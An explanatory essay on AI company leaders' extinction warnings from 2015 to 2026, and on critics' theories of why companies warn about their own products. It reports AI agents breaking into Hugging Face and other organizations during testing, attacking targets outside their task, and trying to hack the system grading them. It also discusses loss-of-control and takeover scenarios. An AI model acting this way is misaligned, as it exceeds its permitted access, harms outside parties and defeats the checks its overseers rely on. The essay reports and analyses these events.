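# Extinction warnings by AI company leaders, and the problem of company-sponsored safety messages

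## What AI company leaders have said about extinction

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train the most capable AI models now available to the public. Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021 and which makes the Claude models. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. All three have signed a public statement that treats human extinction from AI as a real danger, and they continue to build the technology.

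Researchers call that danger an existential risk, meaning the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. The same leaders warn of other harms, including mass unemployment, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and journalists often put all of these under one headline about doom. Mass unemployment would not be an extinction, though an engineered pandemic might come close to one. The exact wording of each statement therefore matters, and so does its date, because the tone has shifted more than once.

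### Origins of the worry

Fears of losing control to intelligent machines are older than any of the AI companies. In 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing predicted that machines would eventually take control from people. Within ten years another mathematician, Norbert Wiener, warned that intelligent machines would pursue their own goals and that people would be unable to stop them, according to ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a more intelligent successor, which could do the same. Good called this an "intelligence explosion"; the current term is recursive self-improvement. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* laid out the argument at length and introduced it to many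 people in Silicon Valley.

Altman had read Bostrom. In February 2015, while running the startup incubator Y Combinator and about ten months before co-founding OpenAI, he published a blog post called "Machine intelligence, part 1". He wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought some other threats, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. He also thought the machine would not have to be evil to wipe people out. In the scenario he found more probable, it would not care about them and would kill them while pursuing some other goal that needed the resources they were using.

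### The Senate hearing and the statement of May 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months the argument about extinction had spread beyond specialist blogs. In March 2023 more than 1,000 technologists and researchers, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in developing the largest models. Few people at the leading laboratories signed it.

Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read him the 2015 sentence and suggested that he might have had the effect on jobs in mind. Altman answered the question about jobs. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the industry who was testifying beside him, pointed out that Altman still had not named his worst fear. Altman then said that the industry might cause "significant harm to the world". He added a line that *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,'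 Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) quoted: "I think if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong." He did not mention extinction in this answer, but that month he did support strong measures, including a government license for makers of the most advanced models and an international body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Two weeks after the hearing, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a 22-word statement. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from A.I. should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed, including Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed. They had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta, had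 not signed on the day of release.

Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that the statement was deliberately short. He said a list of 30 policies "dilutes the message", while a single sentence could unite people who disagreed about remedies. He also described the statement as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such fears only in private. Because the sentence includes no probability, date, mechanism or policy, a signature reveals little about the signer's view. Someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could sign it as honestly as someone who put it at one in two.

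### Different tones, 2023 to early 2026

After 2023 Altman talked less about extinction and more about abundance. In February 2024 the Axios column *Behind the Curtain* summarized his stance as a belief that AI would probably be great, provided people took care not to destroy humanity. In his September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age", he forecast massive prosperity and discussed the downsides only briefly, focusing on labor markets. "The Gentle Singularity", from June 2025, was mostly reassuring, as its title suggests, though Altman listed alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend, as still to be solved. His policy position also changed. In 2023 he had favored licensing, but in May 2025 he told a Senate committee that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before companies release powerful models.

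On a podcast in October 2023, Amodei gave a 10% to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization. His estimate combined the risks of a model going wrong by itself, people or nations misusing one, and AI setting off a conflict. By February 2024, Axios was reporting the same range as the chance that AI "could destroy humanity", a narrower and worse event. In 2025, he told Axios there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

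Amodei's warnings about jobs are separate from his warnings about extinction. In May 2025 he warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, left out "entry-level" and reported the figure as half of all white-collar jobs, which shows how easily these predictions are exaggerated when repeated. The same article, drawn from a podcast interview, quotes Amodei objecting to a label that such warnings had earned him. "I get very angry when people call me a doomer," he said. He attributed his urgency about AI's benefits to his father's death from an illness that became largely curable a few years later. He also called the argument that nobody can build AI safely "nonsense."

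In January 2026 Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", a 20,000-word essay (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*). "Humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power," he wrote in a passage quoted by Quartz, and he doubted that existing institutions were mature enough to wield it. He proposed separate remedies for several dangers, only some of which could end in extinction: AI systems that escape control, people who use AI for mass destruction, regimes that use it to seize power, and economic upheaval.

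After signing the 2023 statement, Hassabis argued that governments should take AI risk as seriously as climate change. On Lex Fridman's podcast in July 2025, he declined to give his probability of catastrophe because a number would imply precision that nobody has. He said only that the risk was "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible".

### September 2026

The warnings that reached the general public followed a series of accidents in the summer of 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Days later, according to ABC7, Anthropic disclosed that three of its own models had broken into three outside organizations during testing. The models were acting as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves with access to software tools. Some observers pointed out that people had switched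 off certain guardrails beforehand.

On Sunday 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a blog post called "An Alien Mind". He wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling up responsibly at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* paired his post with an essay by Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures. Ball described agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks, and called a real loss of control "entirely possible if we do not act".

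Two days later, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post on X. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI. They were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The Information's *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw* reports his fear that AI "could kill us all". Coxon insisted that this was no "marketing stunt", according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by Fortune. The post drew over 110 million views.

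News accounts differ on Coxon's background. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes him as a 27-year-old pretraining researcher who spent a total of three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Fortune's headline implies that he spent all three years at Anthropic, but its story cites Coxon as saying that they covered both companies. A later Associated Press explainer, published by ABC7, refers to "two former Anthropic safety researchers" who aired concerns that week. If Coxon was one of them, the label fits him poorly. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from an enormous body of text, so Coxon had worked on making models more capable and was not speaking as a safety specialist.

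Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure around it, though, as Stanciuc noted, he did not call it fake. He argued that researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to continue.

The story became much bigger when Evan Hubinger, a colleague who leads alignment science at Anthropic and was not resigning, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best, but "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment ...", meaning AI far beyond human ability, and was not clearly on track to find one. Hubinger's statement is one of the few in this record that specify the event (everyone dies), the odds and the period.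 It was one team leader's estimate, and Anthropic did not adopt it as its own.

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board that same week, wrote that unless alignment methods become more robust before superintelligence arrives, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it", after which "most people could die". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." By Friday, The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026) had cited a Bloomberg report that Altman had told OpenAI's staff the company was open to slowing down, perhaps together with other laboratories.

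In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on Saturday 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, making progress drastically faster since about the summer. The second was the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of agents went after targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the system that graded its work, and individual agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. The damage was small, but in six to twelve months a more capable, equally misaligned swarm might be able to take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, possibly costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

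That forecast is alarming, but it is not a forecast of extinction. Amodei wrote that without guardrails the scale of damage would keep rising from there, but he did not say how far. Readers who came to the essay from Hubinger's post could easily mistake the forecast for one of extinction.

Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic committed to do whether or not others followed. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The plan did not call for halting AI development. Amodei said he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about dangerous behavior from the weak models of that time. He argued that current models are worth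 studying, and that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

Musk, whose company SpaceXAI competes with Anthropic and also sells it data center capacity, answered "Dario is right", according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier". *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces a post in which he called the matter "a primary topic of discussions" at OpenAI in recent weeks. He also promised outside evaluators the same access.

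Altman explained in further posts that pacing meant progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be", not that it should stop. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman*, reported that OpenAI would not wait for Congress or for an exemption from antitrust law. The company had begun to write safety cases, which are explicit arguments that a step is safe enough to take, before training runs likely to raise capability significantly. Altman also named "two ways AI progress could go very badly" (Scribner, 2026, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*). These were losing control of AI alignment and a dangerous concentration of power, according to Revell (2026), in *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future*. The first restates the fear in his 2015 post in milder language. The second is a political danger that people could create with AI that obeys them perfectly.

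President Donald Trump replied in a post that Monday, 14 September, that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was "a HOAX", and that efforts to limit the technology were part of a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China. He said the one guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever requested regulation that could bankrupt them. Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026) notes that Trump put the warnings in the same class as climate change and the investigation into Russian election interference, while his adviser David Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

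In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dated 30 November, Amodei (2026) pointed out that the White House had by then issued an Accord on Super Intelligence, which recommended steps similar to the outside evaluators he had proposed. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and asked for legislation that included speed limits. On the same day, Altman went further than he had in September. "We need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people," he wrote, adding that the limits should rise as safety measures improve. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, found it comic that the head of OpenAI was wishing for someone to slow AI down.

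### What a p(doom) is

Insiders call an estimate like Hubinger's 10% a p(doom), from the notation P(X) for the probability of an event X. "Doom" has no agreed meaning, and the published figures measure different things.

| Speaker | Figure | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, 2023 | 10–25% | Catastrophe on the scale of civilization, misuse included | None given |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given |
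| Geoffrey Hinton, 2024 | 10–20% | Human extinction | 30 years |
| Elon Musk | Up to 20% | AI catastrophe | None given |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years |

A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, while the same risk spread over thirty years is about a third of 1% a year. Hubinger's figure and the lower end of Hinton's look similar, but one implies about three times the annual risk of the other.

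Engineers can estimate the risk of a plane crash by counting flights, but nobody can count human extinctions, so a p(doom) expresses how strongly one person expects that outcome, given what they know. A researcher who says 10% may mean roughly that the arguments are serious, that no one has refuted them, and that even odds would be too high. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, the figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a laboratory. People outside hear it as a safety rating, and they would not accept a one-in-ten risk from a drug, a nuclear reactor or a plane. The article imagines Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, and that Boeing does not yet know how to make it safe.

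Someone who sincerely puts a risk at 10% has the same reason to act whether the number came from counting or from judgment, so this isn't simply a misunderstanding on the public's part. A vague estimate is a reason to look for more evidence before continuing, but the vagueness doesn't lower the risk estimate. Insiders have a better objection to the Boeing comparison. A safety chief can ground the plane, but many AI researchers believe that if they stop, a less careful rival will continue the work.

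Amodei has raised a different complaint, although he has supplied some of the best-known figures himself. He wrote in November that it is a mistake to imagine building AI as rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on how companies train their models and how societies govern them. He thinks people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices. This is a fair point, but the figures still have meaning because a forecast can include a guess about how people will choose. Two people with the same p(doom) may therefore disagree about nearly everything else. One may think the technical problem is close to hopeless, while the other thinks companies could solve it but probably won't make the effort.

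### Leaders who dismiss the risk

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that AI companies train on, calls the dangers overblown. On the day of the "hoax" posts, he was on stage at a technology conference in Los Angeles when Trump called. Huang put the call on speaker, and Trump assured the audience that "the robots will not be taking over", according to Basu. The two agreed that there was too much alarmism about AI. Huang's view does not come from a low opinion of the technology, since that same month, Axios reported, he was among the industry figures who spoke openly of the arrival of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

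LeCun reached a similar conclusion from nearly the opposite premise. In October 2024 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that talk of AI as an existential threat was "complete B.S." He argues that language models lack lasting memory, the ability to plan and any grasp of the physical world, and so will not lead to superhuman intelligence. Separately, he argues that the wish to dominate comes from evolution among social animals, and that a machine could be very intelligent without having it.

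Other prominent figures have not joined the warnings, but they hold neither of those positions. The investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in 2023, wants companies to build faster and expects something close to a utopia. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, uses the phrase "catastrophic risks to society", but Axios quoted her applying it to misinformation, workforce disruption, bias and privacy breaches.

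LeCun's first argument is weaker now than it was in 2023. A skeptic could then reasonably say that AI systems were too crude to threaten anyone, but the break-ins of July 2026 make that hard to defend. Greater capability does not refute his second argument, which is about motive. However, Altman's 2015 scenario required only a goal and indifference to whatever stood in the way, not a wish to dominate. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a task and a grader, and by Amodei's account that was enough to make them target systems that nobody had asked them to touch.

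## Why a company would warn about its own product

Companies usually play down the dangers of what they sell. In December 1953, the heads of several US cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the scientific findings against smoking. They decided to call for more research instead of disputing them directly. Kayser-Bril (2026) recounts the meeting in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, and adds that even nuclear power companies, which really can cause catastrophes, have always minimized the risk.

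The heads of the leading AI companies warn that their own product could cause human extinction. Some critics suspect the warnings are meant to attract money, bring in rules that hurt smaller rivals, or draw attention away from harms that AI already causes. Other observers point to the value of a responsible reputation, and some think the leaders mean what they say. One person can have all of these motives, but they lead to different expectations about who would warn, when, and to whom. The record is now long enough to check some of those expectations.

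### Danger as a sales pitch

According to the hype argument, a warning of extinction advertises the product as powerful and therefore valuable, since AI that could end civilization must be extraordinarily capable. Investors want a share of the most capable technology, customers fear being left behind without it, and journalists spread the message for free. Brian Merchant made this case in the *Los Angeles Times* in 2023. In a passage reprinted in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, he wrote that a company selling "the fearsome power that your service promises" need not worry about scaring off customers. Joseph Bernstein had made a similar point about Facebook, arguing that critics who blamed the platform for Brexit and the 2016 US election were unintentionally telling advertisers that its advertising worked.

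Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the word "criti-hype" for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". The critic can be anyone, including an opponent of the industry who accepts its inflated claims and presents them as threats. Writers now often use the word more narrowly. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the campaign group Pull the Plug, applies it to exaggerated self-criticism that companies use to promote their technology. Because this use adds a motive to Vinsel's description of what criticism does, it needs separate evidence of that motive.

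Several writers revived the argument after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026. The technology critic Paris Marx holds that stories of rogue agents generate press and impress investors, while the greater threat is the companies' damage to the environment (Marx, 2026, *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*). O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, also links the apocalyptic talk to the industry's desire for capital. Richard Seymour is more careful about motive in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He doesn't doubt that Coxon and Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic team leader who backed him, speak in good faith, but he thinks they are confused. In his view, a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat, and the doom scenario depends on forgetting that "goal" was a figure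 of speech. If Seymour is right, the warnings are wrong but not necessarily calculated.

The best-known evidence that the warnings are hype is their timing, though this evidence is weaker than it looks. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch*, from May 2026, points out that Anthropic raised $30 billion, at a valuation of $380 billion, seventeen days after Dario Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology". In May an Anthropic co-founder's prediction of self-improving AI appeared on the same day as a report that the company was seeking tens of billions more. But investors were almost certainly negotiating the $30 billion deal before the essay came out, and Anthropic raises money and issues warnings so often that some of each will fall close together by chance. A better test would compare the warnings in fundraising months with those in other months, but none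 of these critics makes that comparison.

Altman's record is some evidence against the argument that extinction warnings are hype. Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI's need for capital grew enormously, yet he went from talking about extinction to talking about abundance. If he had found that warnings helped raise money, he would have had a strong reason to keep making them.

People also dispute whether the warnings or the money came first. Michael Serazio, a communication professor at Boston College, notes that the March 2023 letter calling for a pause preceded hundreds of billions of dollars of investment (Serazio, 2026, *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*). *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical paper, offers a simpler account in which ChatGPT made people want to invest in AI, and the rush of investment made other people worry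 about where it would lead. That seems more plausible to me than an open letter setting off the boom, though the warnings may have helped a little.

Anthropic's prospectus is a better test. A company must publish this document before it first sells shares to the public, and if danger attracts investors, the company should stress it there. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share the concern, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from one catastrophic incident. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts 69,800 words in the section on risks, compared with 15,600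 in Meta's filing.

The length proves little, because much of the section covers ordinary matters such as computing contracts and lawsuits. Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, used 50,400 words for its own. The extinction warning doesn't prove much either, because companies have to tell investors about serious risks, and after Hubinger's post, Anthropic's lawyers could hardly leave the subject out. Two days after Coxon's post, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) already discussed how they might word it.

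In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) found that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as a routine engineering matter and plays down the danger "quite a lot". He concluded that the company wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible. A company that believed fear of extinction sold shares would not play down the danger. Legal caution may also have softened the language, but lawyers tend to soften promises more readily than warnings.

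Mowshowitz also found support for the hype argument in the filing. As he reads it, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Six weeks earlier, Amodei had given that same process as a reason to slow down, so he is selling the capability that frightens him. Anthropic also still needs money, since it has about $131 billion on hand and roughly $800 billion in computing commitments.

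Coxon insisted that his warning was no marketing stunt, but Serazio replies that a warning can be "*both* alarmist and advertising". If AI can wipe out civilization, he jokes, it can surely handle some work emails. He says the effect occurs whether or not anyone intends it. A true and sincere warning can therefore still profit Anthropic. Serazio's argument is hard to refute because it makes no claim about why Amodei or Coxon spoke. It does assume that the warnings make people value AI more, which he doesn't measure. His own study of more than seventy AI commercials found themes of empowerment and efficiency, which suggests that companies prefer to sell convenience when they pay for the message.

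The warnings may also put people off. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* describes founders who have told the public for years that AI could replace them or worse, and now seem baffled that people believed them. Serazio himself calls AI deeply unpopular, which is not a result a marketing department would choose. However, fear of extinction is only one possible cause, alongside lost jobs and electricity bills, and a product can be unpopular with voters while investors compete to fund it.

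### The companies that do not warn

Most leaders of the richest technology companies have either dismissed fears about AI or not mentioned extinction, though they would presumably talk about it if doing so served the industry in general. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, told WIRED in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of artificial general intelligence. Asked in 2016 whether fears of an AI takeover were valid or hysterical, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta answered "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, called the idea overhyped in 2018, and his successor, Andy Jassy, praised generative AI in his 2024 letter to shareholders without mentioning extinction. Jensen Huang of Nvidia told the *New Yorker* in 2023 that AI was no different from how microwaves work. The exceptions include Elon Musk, who has warned about AI for more than a decade, and Microsoft's chief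 technology officer, Kevin Scott, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

Zuckerberg seems to have thought such warnings were bad for business. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, he invited Musk to a meeting in 2014, hoping to persuade him to tone them down. Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook were endangering the world.

This is good evidence against the idea that "Big Tech" invented the fear, but weaker evidence against a narrower claim about OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft and Amazon had large, profitable businesses before the AI boom. A young company with enormous costs and one kind of product has to persuade investors that the product will change everything, so perhaps only such a company needs people to believe that AI could cause human extinction.

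Huang is the difficult case for that reply. Nvidia depends on AI spending as much as any company, and he eagerly promotes the technology's power while dismissing its dangers. Evidently a chief executive can promote AI as world-changing without warning that it might kill people. The hype argument explains why a warning might help a company, but not why the company would choose it over a promise to cure cancer, which conveys as much power without frightening anyone.

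### Rules that keep rivals out

One explanation is regulatory capture, in which rules serve the companies they regulate, for example by keeping out smaller rivals. On this account, warnings frighten lawmakers into requiring licenses, safety tests and audits, which have large fixed costs. A $10 million compliance bill is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year, but it could bankrupt a startup. Developers of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, might be unable to comply at any price if the law held them responsible for every later use.

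In October 2023, Andrew Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* that large companies were spreading the "bad idea that AI could make us go extinct" to get lawmakers to impose strict rules, Business Insider reported. Ng co-founded Google Brain, one of the teams that became Google DeepMind, and taught Altman at Stanford. TechNewsWorld's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI* quotes him as saying that some of these companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source". Ng had good grounds for suspicion, because Altman had recently asked the Senate to license the makers of the most advanced models, and OpenAI would have been well placed to get a license.

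Kayser-Bril gives nearly the opposite account of what the companies wanted. In 2021, he writes, the European Commission's list of AI risks did not include the collapse of society. Politicians were concerned with discrimination, polluted information and deepfakes, and the AI Act, the EU's main law on the subject, threatened to cost the companies money. The open letters followed in 2023. That September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement and moments later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. Within months, by his account, she was pushing to weaken much of the Act. Kayser-Bril thinks executives probably noticed how well the extinction story worked and kept telling it, and he does not think they plotted this together.

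Ng thinks the warnings were meant to bring strict rules, while Kayser-Bril thinks they were meant to prevent them. Each theory makes a clear prediction, but a critic who uses whichever one fits can treat any law, or the absence of one, as proof of regulatory capture.

Each theory on its own fits part of the record. Ng's explains why Altman asked for licenses in 2023 but not why he opposed them two years later. Ng's own impressions also suggest that the alleged plan was going badly in Washington. In *Keep Open Source Free*, he wrote that senior US officials tended to roll their eyes at the subject of extinction, though he found the EU more receptive. Kayser-Bril's theory fits Altman's reversal and the sequence of events in Brussels, but that sequence has other possible causes, including ordinary lobbying by companies that never mentioned extinction. Kayser-Bril also rests part of his case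 on executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023 and then ignored it, but few people at the leading laboratories had signed the letter calling for one.

The warnings of 2026 are hard to explain as a bid for friendly rules, because the federal government was hostile to them. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). But not all of the company's political trouble came from warning about extinction. The most damaging dispute, in which President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, began when the company refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

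Amodei's proposed speed limits could be evidence of either sincere concern or self-interest. They would slow Anthropic, which is at the front, but they might also keep it there, since a rival cannot overtake under a limit that applies to everyone. The details of any bill, and how the companies lobby on it, will be better evidence of their motives than the speeches.

### Attention drawn away from present harms

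The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, are among the best-known critics who argue that talk of a future catastrophe draws attention away from people AI is hurting now. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argued in Undark in 2023 that fixing biased systems, limiting surveillance or cutting energy use costs money and displeases shareholders. He predicted that reducing the risk of extinction would mean vague white papers, workshops led by philosophers and some donations to computer science laboratories. A company would therefore prefer the public to worry about the problem that is cheaper to address. Calo granted that society can in theory deal with both, but he said that money and attention are finite and that the signers of the 2023 statement had themselves asked for extinction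 to be a "priority".

Calo's argument is about who benefits from the signers' fear. He thought most of them were sincere, and he called some of them mentors and friends.

Later scholars have broadened the complaint. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) uses "wishful worries" to mean imagined threats that overshadow urgent problems. According to *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026), catastrophic stories hide strained power grids, depleted water, exploited workers, stolen intellectual property and invasive surveillance. It describes a habit of explaining a complicated problem by its most visible symptom and ignoring the institutions that produced it. Philip Ball, a physicist turned writer, makes the popular version of the case in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026).

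The argument claims that readers who hear about extinction care less about bias or surveillance, and that companies issue the warnings for that purpose. Researchers can test the first claim by experiment, but the second needs evidence of the companies' motives. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* questions a further claim, that talk of extinction gave technology executives their influence over AI policy. Their existing wealth and power are a more likely source.

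The leaders sometimes draw attention to nearer harms, which they would avoid if their extinction warnings were meant as a distraction. Calo's list of those harms includes displaced workers, and Amodei has done more than almost anyone to make people fear for their jobs. His company's prospectus also discusses cyberattacks, surveillance states and concentrated wealth. The distraction argument is stronger for water, copyright and the treatment of workers, which feature little in the leaders' famous warnings.

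Calo's claim about cost is much less convincing now that Amodei is asking for limits on how fast new models are developed. White papers and workshops are cheap, but those limits would be very expensive for an AI company if a government imposed them. Calo also saw no obvious path from the models of 2023 to a system that could get around every effort to contain it. The break-ins of July 2026 make it harder to call loss of control a purely imaginary problem that competes with real ones, because an AI agent that hacks another company's servers is a present harm as well as a warning about future ones.

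### Recruits and reputation

A company can also use a warning to set itself apart from its competitors, by saying that the technology is dangerous and that it, unlike the others, takes the danger seriously. The New Republic calls this claim to be the responsible company both a moral one and a "competitive moat". Cautious customers may prefer such a supplier, and officials may trust its advice. The company can also hire people who would refuse to work for one that dismissed their fears, including many of those who study how to control AI. Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic despite his own estimate of the danger, is an example.

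Seymour recounts in Jacobin that fear of what AI might do was part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. Anthropic made a similar appeal to fear when it broke away from OpenAI.

Anthropic still presents itself this way to investors. On the first page of its prospectus, the company says its legal form is consistent with its "commitment to artificial intelligence (“AI”) safety and responsibility". It is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose, in this case the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this duty could lead some investors to value the shares less.

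For five years, however, Anthropic could discuss existential risk to distinguish its product without having to put the risk in a document that its officers and directors would sign, as the website The State of AI pointed out shortly before the filing.

Concern for reputation explains better than hype why some companies warn and others don't. Nvidia sells chips and has little need to recruit people who worry about superintelligence, while Anthropic was built by such people and competes to hire more of them. But a company that wants to look responsible should say both that the danger is real and that it has the danger under control. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence makes it harder to present the company as the careful choice. Workers who join because they believe the warnings may also later judge the company by them, as Coxon did.

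### Belief, and the fear of a worse builder

The last explanation is that the leaders believe their warnings but build AI anyway, because they expect someone else to build it if they don't. David Krueger, an AI researcher, defended a version of this explanation before a Canadian parliamentary committee. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he called the idea that extinction warnings are a corporate publicity stunt "demonstrably false". He said that he had worked in the field since well before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and that the concerns go back decades. He allowed that the chief executives might sometimes exaggerate to promote their products. But he thought they were mostly desperate, because they could see that they were a few years from building something that scared them, and they wanted someone to step in and defuse the race.

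Krueger mentioned the wish to make "tons of money" as a motive, along with the belief that somebody else would build the technology anyway. He also said that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity as the next step in evolution. Someone who wants this could fully believe an extinction warning and still work on AI without misgivings.

The history supports Krueger's account of where the fear came from. Turing, Wiener and Good's warnings and Altman's 2015 post all predate OpenAI and Anthropic. People without a company to promote say the same things today. Stuart Russell, an academic computer scientist, has accused technology executives of playing Russian roulette with humanity (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*). Some skeptics also accept that the belief is sincere. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026),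 Gary Marcus rejects Coxon's forecast and thinks the focus on doom has made matters worse, but he values Coxon's thread as evidence of what people at OpenAI and Anthropic are thinking.

Someone who believes AI might kill them could still build it if they think their involvement lowers the risk. Suppose a leader puts the chance of catastrophe at 15% if only less careful companies develop the technology, and at 10% if the leader's own company does too. Taking part then lowers the risk by five percentage points, and the leader can consistently find the remaining 10% terrifying. Jacobin's Seymour describes this reasoning more sourly, writing that "the risk is the justification".

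The arithmetic depends on the 15%, which nobody can check and every founder has a reason to overestimate. The founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and every later laboratory cannot all be right that theirs is the most careful. The arithmetic also leaves out the fact that each new competitor gives the others a reason to hurry. A company that is more careful than its rivals may therefore still raise the total risk.

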